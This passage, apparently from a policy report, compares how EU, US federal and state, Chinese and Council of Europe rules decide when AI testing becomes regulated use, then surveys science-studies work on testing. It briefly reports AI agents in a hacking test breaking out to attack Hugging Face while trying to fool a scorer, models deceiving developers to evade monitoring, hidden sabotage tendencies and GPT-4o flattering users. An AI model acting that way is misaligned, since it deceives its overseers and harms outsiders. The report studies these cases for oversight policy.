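Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* dates the wider testing rules to 2 August 2026. Articles 72 and 73 are also formally in force, but they concern high-risk systems, and the provisions that define those systems do not apply yet. Providers therefore have little to monitor or report under either article until the end of 2027.

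The new bans, which took effect this month, show that the market boundary applies even to the most harmful products. A company may not sell or put into service a system intended to make such images. If a system is not intended to make them but foreseeably could, the company needs reasonable safeguards before release and must correct reported misuse afterwards. The ban on providers still lets them develop a system technically able to generate images, and it leaves room for authorised testing of the safeguards.

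If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible, though a company may not be able to control changes to a tool built on a hosted model like Larch.

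The official reason for the delay was that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to show compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has gained time without fixing this. Someone who thinks the Act demands too little could make a similar complaint, since the omnibus also left the research exclusions and the status of internal deployment as unclear as before. But extending supervised trials to medical devices was a real change, because it gave developers a lawful route under the Act from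 the laboratory to the ward when the duties for routine use were still more than two years away.

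## Where American, Chinese and treaty rules draw the line

Outside the EU, many AI rules are triggered by something other than sale or first use. California's law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, applies from the day a company starts a large enough training run. American federal policy depends on how well a model can hack, and China's main rules depend on whether the public can use the service. A Council of Europe treaty covers research only when a test could interfere with people's rights. Larch's developer could therefore be subject to only one of these rules on a given day.

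### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of the order is about defending government computers. Section 3 matters most to AI developers because it directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify.

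The threshold depends on what a model can do, so a model can cross it during development. Larch's developer could ask the government whether Larch has crossed it. If it has, the developer could give officials access to Larch for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer would choose those partners together. Officials would get access before the forty firms in Larch's limited release, and well before the public.

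Every step in the order is voluntary, and Section 3 expressly gives no authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. The 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the order's terms. Because the order counts the 30 days back from a release to partners, access would never fall due if a company kept Larch for its own staff.

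The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the review would make agencies' own systems a target, because they would collect sensitive details about the most capable models in one place.

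The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework. They finished on time, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, but the government did not publish the framework. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, asked for the records and sued to get them. In September it received 132 pages, which, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, disclosed very little of the policy.

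Some secrecy is easy to defend, since a published hacking test would show developers what to train for and attackers what to look for. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects instead to the NSA both setting the standard and deciding whether a model meets it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. It proposes that the models be assessed by federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and take no money from the developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. An extra assessor would add time to a review that may last only 30 days. The federation also wants published criteria for trusted partners, since a hospital or bank can't tell whether it would qualify.

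### The September accord

On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed dates with a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

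These commitments apply to the company from a fixed date and are not triggered by any event in a model's life. This makes the accord the closest federal policy to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large developers rather than models. An auditor hired on these terms could in principle examine training, staff use and hacking tests as well as products. But the pledges are voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

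In October the task force also told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The consequences of not reporting may be unclear to a company that has signed only a voluntary accord.

### What developers go through in practice

A company whose model is good at hacking has reason to treat the voluntary review as almost compulsory. The shutdown of Claude Fable and the delay to ChatGPT-5.6, which the Cato Institute criticised, show why. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the current approach. The order creates no licence, but the government has other powers, such as export controls, and has shown that it will use them.

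For other dangers, developers mostly evaluate their own models. Another paper from the same federation, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), finds that safety claims still rest on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors they chose. NIST had earlier made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results.

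The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for which Rao and colleagues studied monitoring, has the broadest remit of any federal centre for such testing, but it is small. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The centre has had no permanent head since the last one resigned after a few months, and it has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

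Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, and outsiders would find it hard to notice softened findings without published reports.

Even a well-funded laboratory test would miss much of the harm. When the administration's plans first became known, the research institute Data & Society objected to relying on "a single point of intervention, in a lab environment". The institute's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* calls for measures throughout development and use, including audits, impact assessments and data protection, and cites the centre's own work on monitoring in support. The institute also complained that the proposed working group had places for government and industry but none for independent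 researchers, workers or the communities that AI affects.

The order that Trump later signed is narrower than the plan Data & Society criticised, because its benchmark measures only hacking. A defender could fairly answer that a laboratory can measure this kind of ability, and that nobody proposed using a classified cyber test to find biased recruitment software. But Section 3 provides nothing for a rejected job applicant.

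### California, New York and Illinois

The states have gone further, and their laws are very similar. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, and finds that all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law has been in effect since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

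Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. If Larch's developer had $2 billion in revenue last year and plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, the law covers it from the first day of training. The developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

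A second duty depends on deployment, which the law defines as making a model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. METR's testing of Larch would therefore not be deployment, but the hospital group's first use of it would be. By then the developer must publish a transparency report, and a large developer must include a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. No official has to approve the report or the model.

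A model that only the company's staff use is never deployed in this sense, but SB 53 covers internal use separately. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state's emergency office a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. Kwon and Casper point out that the state receives these summaries without the underlying test data, and that no rule specifies which changes to a model require an update between summaries.

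Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident;
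- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

These thresholds are high. Nobody has reported a death, an injury or a billion dollars of damage from the attack on Hugging Face, so it would have to qualify under the last heading. The agents were trying to fool a scorer in a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception, but lawyers could still dispute whether they had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. So a law written to collect evidence about dangerous models may not have clearly required a report of the best-known incident of 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that California will need to make sure the government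 receives enough information about serious incidents.

New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that pose certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It also counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for purposes such as training and evaluation. The legislature later amended the Act. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the New York and Illinois laws now share California's basic template, and Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two.

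New York's rules still differ from California's in two ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and they must register with the state. Kwon and Casper think registration helps officials know which companies to watch, but it doesn't reveal which models those companies are running internally.

Illinois requires independent safety audits of frontier developers under a law Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first law to do so. Its other duties resemble those in California and New York. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* lists a safety framework, transparency reports, critical incident reports and disclosure statements filed with the state.

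Each year, the audits compare each company's conduct with its own framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). New York's Act once had a similar clause, but it was dropped during months of negotiation in which the industry had heavy influence. Such an audit can catch a developer that breaks its promises, but it can't catch promises that were too weak to begin with. If Larch's framework required only one round of tests a year, Larch would pass by running that round.

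The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois approach to securities law, which requires companies to disclose facts and leaves others to judge them. But an investor who dislikes a prospectus can decline to invest, while a patient in the hospital group never chose Larch and is unlikely to read its developer's safety framework. Disclosure protects that patient only if a hospital, a journalist or a regulator reads the framework and acts on it.

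Supporters reasonably answer that nobody yet knows enough to write better rules. The American Enterprise Institute considers compulsory transparency the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* similarly argues that companies should design the safeguards and disclose their evidence because they hold most of the expertise, while governments verify their claims and learn what later laws should require. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. So far, though, the states have done more about disclosure than about verification, and only Illinois requires an outside audit.

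### Three bills in Congress

According to Hashim and colleagues, three federal bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation system for advanced AI, with power to block the release of dangerous models. The bills differ on who does the testing and how early.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would have independent verification organisations examine a model and require its developer to get approval before releasing it. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards, so it prescribes the least. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the first version of that bill, in July, had Republican sponsors and aimed for uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The revision leaves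 stronger state laws in place. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, has not formally joined the revision.

The SAFE AI Act would begin regulation earliest, placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal deployment as well as before release. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities. It could require people to oversee AI research, in effect banning fully automated research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders.

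Kwon and Casper found that an earlier proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would have had no way to enforce its rules against a model that stayed inside the company. SAFE would close that gap. It might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test, but evaluators working inside OpenAI could have asked whether the test was properly isolated. A government that tests models itself would also risk such an attack, because its evaluators would be running models that can break out of their test environments.

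None of the bills has become law. SAFE is still a discussion draft, and Representative Celeste Maloy is its only Republican backer. Most of it would take effect 18 months after enactment, but the power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

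### China's line at the public

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They don't apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A Chinese developer of a model like Larch could train it, test it and let thousands of staff write software with it without coming under the Measures. Unlike the exclusion for scientific research in the EU's AI Act, this exclusion doesn't depend on purpose, so it covers even a purely commercial project as long as the public can't use it.

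An AI provider must carry out a security assessment and file its service with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators interpret this condition broadly enough to include general chatbots. The Measures don't describe the filing as a licence, but regulators test the service and expect the provider to finish filing before launch, so in practice the procedure works much like approval. By the end of 2024, the administration had accepted filings for 302 services. Another 105 applications, built on models already filed, had completed a simpler local registration.

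A technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024, describes the assessment. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Many of the dangers the document lists are political, such as undermining the state, but they also include discrimination and breaches of privacy.

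A service could give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass. The test can therefore catch a model that often produces forbidden content, but it provides no assurance about rare failures. Even after 1,000 perfect answers, a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 would remain plausible. Rare failures therefore have to be dealt with under the later duties, which require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model (for example, by further training) and report the matter to the authorities.

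Later changes have mostly added duties for services offered to the public. Since September 2025 providers have had to label AI-generated content, and in November 2025 a national standard replaced the technical document. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commit the state to supporting AI research and strengthening risk monitoring, but they don't change the point at which the 2023 Measures start to apply.

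China also regulates some research. Under separate measures on ethics in science and technology, in force since December 2023, an ethics committee must approve research on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, or on highly autonomous decision systems that affect safety or health, and outside experts must conduct a second review. A developer could therefore need an ethics review for a model long before the rules on public services apply. But China's approach leaves a gap where the incidents of 2026 occurred, because the 2023 Measures would not require a security assessment for a model that a company never opened to the public, however well the model could hack.

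### A treaty that looks at the effects of a test

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. Signing alone doesn't bind a state to the convention's duties. The convention could take effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, had ratified it.

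The convention covers activities throughout the life of an AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing or similar activities are done in a way that could interfere with those interests. In that case, the convention applies even if nobody has been harmed.

This differs from the EU's exception for real-world conditions, which depends largely on whether a test leaves the laboratory. If a public hospital in a country that has ratified the convention ran the dosing tool on old patient records, the test would stay in the laboratory, but the convention might already apply because careless handling of the records could violate patients' privacy. The wording also suits a hacking test that its designers believe is sealed, because it depends less on whether they meant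 the agents to reach a stranger's computers than on whether the agents could.

Almost any test has some potential to interfere with somebody's rights, so if states read the phrase broadly, little of the exclusion remains. If they instead require a serious and foreseeable risk, a developer can argue that an accident like the one at OpenAI was neither serious nor foreseeable. The convention lets each country decide how to read the phrase.

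The convention also leaves many other decisions to states. They must adopt measures to identify and reduce risks, monitor systems and, where appropriate, require testing before first use and after significant changes. They must apply these duties to public authorities and to companies acting on those authorities' behalf. Each state can choose whether to apply the same duties to other companies or address the risks by other means. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. Even if the United States ratified the convention, it would probably not cover the NSA's classified tests.

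### The triggers side by side

| Rule | What brings a developer or system into scope | Early duty | Later duty | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA finds that a model's hacking ability exceeds a classified threshold, and the developer takes part | None compulsory; optional access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None for developers | No separate provision |
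| September accord | A company signs | Voluntary: safety team, external auditor and internal standards, on fixed dates | Voluntary: review by a board committee | Depends on how each company carries out its pledges |
| California, SB 53 | A company begins training with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework; transparency report by the time of deployment | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Framework must cover it; regular summaries to the state |
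| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California, plus registration | Incident reports within 72 hours | Similar to California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to California | Safety framework, transparency reports and disclosure statements | Incident reports to the state; annual independent audit | Similar to California |
| China, 2023 Measures | A provider offers a generative service to the mainland public | Security assessment and filing for services that could influence opinion; separate ethics rules cover some research | Remove illegal content, correct the model and report | Excluded if the public has no access |
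| Council of Europe convention | An activity could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law; research counts only if testing could do so | States require risk assessment and, where appropriate, testing before first use | States require continued monitoring and new tests after significant changes | Not mentioned by name |

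## The laboratory and society in science and technology studies

Most of these laws treat testing a technology and using it as separate activities, so they must define where testing ends and use begins. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make, test and come to accept knowledge and technologies, have questioned that separation for about forty years. Some argue that a test result means little until people agree that the test resembles real use. Others argue that laboratories and tests change the world they are meant to measure.

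### Whether a test resembles use

In his 1993 article *Testing – One, Two, Three… Testing!*, the sociologist Trevor Pinch set out the basic problem. People usually test a technology to learn how it will behave elsewhere, and Pinch called this inference from test to use "projection". It is sound only if the test resembles the use in the ways that matter, and the result can't establish this because the test measures only how the technology behaves under test conditions.

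Every test differs from use in countless ways. Nobody will worry if the hospital group tests its dosing tool on a computer in one city and runs it on one in another, but doctors will worry if it tests the tool on adults' records and then uses it for children. People tell these cases apart using what they already know about computers, drugs and children. Experts usually agree so readily that they don't notice they have made a judgement.

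Pinch distinguished three kinds of testing by when they happen relative to a technology's use. In prospective testing, people test a technology before it is used and project from the results to how it will work. In current testing, they test one already in use and project to how it is working now. In retrospective testing, they work backwards from a failure. For example, after the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman dipped a piece of the rubber used for its seals into a glass of iced water and showed that it lost its springiness. This helped to explain the accident only if conditions in the glass were similar enough to those in the rocket joint on the freezing morning of the launch.

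Monitoring after release therefore involves projection too. If the hospital group checks 200 of last month's doses, it assumes that they resemble the thousands it did not check. This assumption is usually safer than the one a laboratory has to make, because the checked and unchecked doses involve the same wards, staff and software.

Donald MacKenzie studied a case in which nobody could check the projection. American crews fired unarmed nuclear missiles from California at a lagoon in the Marshall Islands, and engineers used the results to estimate how accurately the missiles would hit the Soviet Union. In a war, the missiles would have flown north across the Arctic. Critics argued that variations in gravity along that route might throw them off course. They also doubted that a missile fitted with instruments and watched by specialists was much like one that had sat in a silo. Marres and Stark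 (2020) explain in *Put to the Test* that MacKenzie concluded that logic and reality alone could not account for why people generally accepted such results. They did so partly because recognised experts agreed on what counted as an adequate test.

In his 1990 book *Inventing Accuracy*, MacKenzie added that the engineers who produced the figures knew their weaknesses, and that opponents of the missiles distrusted them. The most confident people were those who relied on the figures without having produced them. A regulator who reads only a developer's summary of its tests is in much the same position.

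### Firing birds into jet engines

Missiles are an extreme case because nobody wanted to use them, but experts also disagree about how to test jet engines, which are in use every day. *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) describes how manufacturers show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, that a new engine can survive sucking in birds. Engineers run the engine at full climbing power on an outdoor stand and fire dead birds into it from a compressed-air cannon. They fire one four-pound bird (an eight-pound bird for very large engines), a volley of eight 1.5-pound birds, and a volley of sixteen three-ounce birds.

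The large bird may wreck the engine, but the engine must not catch fire, throw blade fragments through its casing or become impossible to shut down. With the smaller birds, it must keep at least three-quarters of its power and run for five more minutes. These rules look precise, but critics dispute nearly every choice behind them:

| Choice | Reason for it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Any species of the right weight, often chicken | Chickens are cheap and easy to get | Birds of equal weight differ in shape and density, which can change the damage |
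| Sixteen small birds | They represent a flock | One airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas |
| One large bird at a time | | Geese, swans and storks fly in flocks |
| 200 knots | This is roughly the speed at takeoff and landing | Aircraft may fly at 250 knots, or sometimes faster, below 10,000 feet |

The argument about speed shows that engineers must already know a good deal about how an engine fails to design even a simple worst-case test. The fan blades cut the bird into slices, and its speed affects the weight of each slice, so a faster collision is not necessarily more dangerous. The FAA says that 200 knots puts the most stress on the weakest part of the blade, but the pilots' association calls this an unproven assumption. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, adds that engineers must also decide which part of the engine is weakest, and in what way.

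### How anyone knows that a test works

Even a realistic test may be poor at detecting what the tester is looking for. The sociologist Harry Collins studied this problem through the search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built their own detectors and found nothing.

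Either Weber was wrong or the other detectors were not good enough. To know whether a detector was good, physicists needed to know whether there were gravitational waves for it to find, which was the question they had built the detectors to answer. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. The problem doesn't arise in a school chemistry class, because the teacher already knows the right answer.

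Larch's developer would face the same circle if it tested Larch for a hidden tendency to sabotage its work and found none. Larch might be harmless, or the test might be unable to bring the tendency out. The developer could calibrate the test by training the tendency into a copy of Larch and seeing whether the test catches it. Physicists similarly fed known pulses of energy into their detectors, but Weber replied that real waves might not resemble the pulses. A tendency that engineers have planted may likewise be easier to find than one that arose by itself. Calibration is still worth doing because a test that misses the planted tendency has clearly failed, but passing this check leaves Pinch's question about similarity open.

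The philosopher Allan Franklin objected that physicists had better grounds for rejecting Weber's results than Collins's account suggests. For example, Weber reported simultaneous signals from his detector and another laboratory's, but the laboratories had recorded their times in different time zones, so the signals were about four hours apart. Far more sensitive instruments detected gravitational waves in 2015, and those waves were much too weak for Weber's detectors to register. This history is good evidence that such disputes can end, but it is compatible with Collins's narrower claim that no single experiment ends them and that scientists must also judge how competently others have done their work.

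### Making the world fit the laboratory

Some laboratory results do hold elsewhere. Louis Pasteur's anthrax vaccine is one example, and in *Give Me a Laboratory and I Will Raise the World*, Latour (1999, first published in 1983) asks how it came to work on farms. In nineteenth-century France, anthrax varied so much from place to place that most people doubted it had a single cause, or that a laboratory in Paris could contribute anything. Pasteur set up a makeshift laboratory on a farm and learned how the disease behaved there. He then took the microbe back to Paris, where he could grow it by itself, change one condition at a time and make mistakes without serious consequences. There he developed a weakened form to use as a vaccine.

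In 1881 Pasteur held a public trial on a farm at Pouilly-le-Fort. About two dozen vaccinated sheep survived an injection of anthrax that killed the unvaccinated ones. Latour argues that the vaccine worked there because Pasteur had reproduced enough of his laboratory's practices on the farm. His team marked and counted the animals, kept the instruments clean and gave the doses on schedule. Other farmers could expect the same success if they did the same. Latour compares scientific facts to trains, which run only where somebody has laid track.

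When veterinarians in Turin tried the vaccine the following year, their vaccinated sheep died. Pasteur said they had injected contaminated blood. He may well have been right, but his explanation also shows how Collins's regress can arise on a farm, because anyone who already believes in a vaccine can treat its failure as evidence of a bad trial.

In eye clinics in Thailand, Google's system rejected many photographs taken in rooms that nurses could not darken. A tester following Pinch would say that the original photographs had been too unlike those from the clinics. Latour's account suggests that the clinics could also be changed, for example by buying blinds. Regulators should then ask what has to change before a test result holds, who will pay for the change, and whether busy nurses can keep it up. If the dosing tool is accurate only when every ward lays out its tables in the same way,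 that layout is part of the product, and the tool's instructions should specify it.

Reorganisation cannot make every result come true. Clean needles would not have saved Pasteur's sheep if the vaccine had been useless. Laboratories can also fail to bring about the reorganisation they need. *Levers and Counterweights* (1991) challenges Latour with the case of an Australian laboratory built to study foreign animal viruses, including foot-and-mouth, which failed to "raise the world" as Pasteur's had.

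### Technologies that people test by using them

Some questions can't be settled in a laboratory because no laboratory is big enough. In *Society as a laboratory* (1994, first published in German in 1989), Krohn and Weyer argue that people often find out whether a theory about a new technology is right only when they put the technology to use. They call this an "implicit experiment". The risks of research are commonly thought to belong inside laboratories, where a wrong theory wastes little more than the researcher's time. In an implicit experiment, society suffers the consequences of a wrong theory and may be unable to undo them.

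Brian Wynne's 1988 article *Unruly Technology* helps to explain why people learn things from using a technology that they don't learn from testing it. Operators develop informal habits that the technology comes to depend on, and the official rules often change later to match. Suppose nurses discover that the dosing tool misreads certain tables, so they start typing in the figures by hand. This avoids the misreadings but introduces typing errors. A laboratory test in which everyone followed the manual would then test a way of working that the nurses no longer used. In the passage that Downer quotes, Wynne says that behind a public image of following rules, experts make uncertain judgements in much more ambiguous conditions.

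Aviation shows how far learning through use can go. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer calculates from accident records that an airliner's critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. Each tenfold gain in reliability requires engineers to allow for events ten times as rare, and eventually tests and models leave out something that matters. Airlines and manufacturers investigated accidents and near misses for decades to find what had been left out. They also kept designs much the same, so what they learned from old aircraft applied to new ones.

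Some of those lessons came from accidents that Downer thinks nobody could have foreseen. In 1988, part of the fuselage of Aloha Airlines Flight 243 tore away in midair. Downer (2010) uses the case in *Anatomy of a disaster* to dispute the idea that every failure must result from an error that someone could have caught. Engineers can hold a false belief for good reasons and discover their mistake only when something breaks.

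Krohn and Weyer's argument can be used to warn about a release or to excuse one, since a company might say it has to release its product to find the dangers that only use can reveal. Most faults in most products can be found before release, however, and a company can still release a product in stages. Many releases also lack what makes an experiment useful. An experimenter decides what to measure, keeps records and knows when to stop. If nobody does these things, people bear the risks of an experiment and learn very little from it. Gross and Krohn (2005), in *Society as experiment*, reply that an experiment need not follow the laboratory model, and that sociologists can study society's own experiments as they happen. An experiment can do without random assignment, but it is hard to see how anyone could learn much from one without records.

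### Tests that change their surroundings

MacKenzie's article opens with the people the Pentagon moved off Kwajalein Island to make room for missile tests. They were living on a small island nearby without reliable water or proper medical care. The analysis, however, is about how experts came to agree on the missiles' accuracy. Marres and Stark think that sociologists should pay more attention to what tests do to people, and should study a test's consequences as well as its findings.

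Nuclear weapons tests, one of their main examples, led to further tests of food, teeth and the government's honesty. In 1945 photographic film at Kodak in New York State began to fog. A physicist traced the cause to packaging made from corn husks in Indiana, which had been contaminated by fallout from the first atomic explosion some 1,300 miles away. From 1958, citizens and scientists in St Louis collected children's milk teeth to find out how much radioactive strontium was reaching their bodies. Children born in 1954 had four times as much in their teeth as those born in 1951, and the survey contributed to the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963.

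The bomb's designers contaminated milk unintentionally, but Marres and Stark argue that the makers of digital technology now change people's surroundings deliberately as part of testing. The navigation app Waze sends most drivers around a developing traffic jam but directs a few into it, without their knowledge, to measure the delay. The app also bases its directions on these measurements, so it changes the traffic it is measuring.

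This criticism differs from the complaint that tests are not realistic enough. In an ordinary field test, the tester looks for a place that resembles normal life and tries not to disturb it. In the tests Marres and Stark discuss, changing the place is part of the purpose. Engineers connect a street or website to a data centre so that they can measure behaviour, influence it and measure it again. They count the test as a success if people behave differently.

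Suppose that recruiters in a city use last year's job applications to test software built on Larch. The test could be perfectly realistic, with real applicants, real vacancies and the recruiters' own computers. But once applicants know that software screens their letters, they will write for the software. Employers may change their advertisements to suit it, and advisers will sell tips on how to score well with it. A year later the software itself will have changed the applications, so a more realistic sample of last year's letters would not have made the test a better guide to the new ones.

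Marres applies the argument to trials of intelligent vehicles on British streets. Marres and Stark write in their preface to the journal issue containing their essay that engineers design such trials to evaluate vehicles and road users, but that the trials can also test society. If pedestrians have to become more predictable before a car can handle them, the trial raises a question about how people should use their streets, and measuring the car's accuracy cannot settle it.

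Marres and Stark also point out that the people involved have unequal power. Users can adjust their own preferences, but only the company can change the system. Outsiders can sometimes run their own tests, as the parents of St Louis did. But after journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles, Facebook restricted outside software in ways that also stopped some independent research.

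The argument fits large online platforms best. It fits a shadow trial of the dosing tool less well, because nobody sees the output and the ward changes very little. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o suggests that the argument matters for chatbots, because the new version was flattering users while the company measured how much they liked it. Marres and Stark say that their examples are material to think with and not a test of competing theories, so their essay shows that such testing exists but not how common it is.

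### How AI tests help make capabilities

STS scholars have also asked what people mean when they say that an AI system "has" a capability. Lucy Suchman's 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions* is the classic starting point. Suchman watched pairs of people use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The designers had given the system a plan for each job, and it followed the users' progress through the buttons they pressed and the covers they opened, so it couldn't hear when they were confused. When they made a mistake that looked like a correct step, it gave the next instruction, which they took as confirmation.

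Suchman concluded that people use plans as rough guides and respond to circumstances as they go, rather than carrying out a plan as a computer runs a program. She called this "situated action". Success at copying depended on the users, the photocopier and what each could detect of the other. Testing the help system alone would not have shown this, just as tests of chatbots alone overstated how well patients using them would do.

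Marres and Sormani (2023), in *Testing ‘AI’*, ask whether the argument still applies to models trained on vast amounts of text. Critics in the 1980s held that automated systems could not take account of context. Modern models plainly do, and even Collins has said that engagement with the internet solves part of the problem. Marres and Sormani reply that engineers usually use "context" to mean earlier words or images, whereas sociologists also include bodies, objects, other people in the room and the situations that an AI system itself creates. The old criticism has turned out to be a poor prediction of what machines could never do, but it is still a useful warning to evaluators that they may have recorded only the part of a situation that they can turn into data.

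Sormani examined how organisers can make a machine's ability look more self-contained than it is. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. The broadcast showed the players and commentators but not the control room or the computers behind the program, so viewers saw what looked like an even contest between one man and one machine. In a documentary about the match, a member of staff says they have to hide the laptop and puts it under the table.

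Sormani also replayed the program's famous 37th move, which had astonished a professional commentator, and found it powerful in terms that a 1979 Go handbook had already described. DeepMind had written on its website that the program "somehow taught the world completely new knowledge", but later changed the wording. Both points bear on what people took the victory to prove.

Gabriel Grill's 2024 paper *Constructing Capabilities* goes further, describing the capabilities of generative AI as "contested constructions" that companies, researchers, journalists and users help to make. When Google announced its Gemini Ultra model, it reported a score of 90% for "general" capability, against 86.4% for ChatGPT. The score came from multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Google, which had a product to sell, decided that these questions stood for general ability. Such figures attract money and users,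 who then find new uses for the model.

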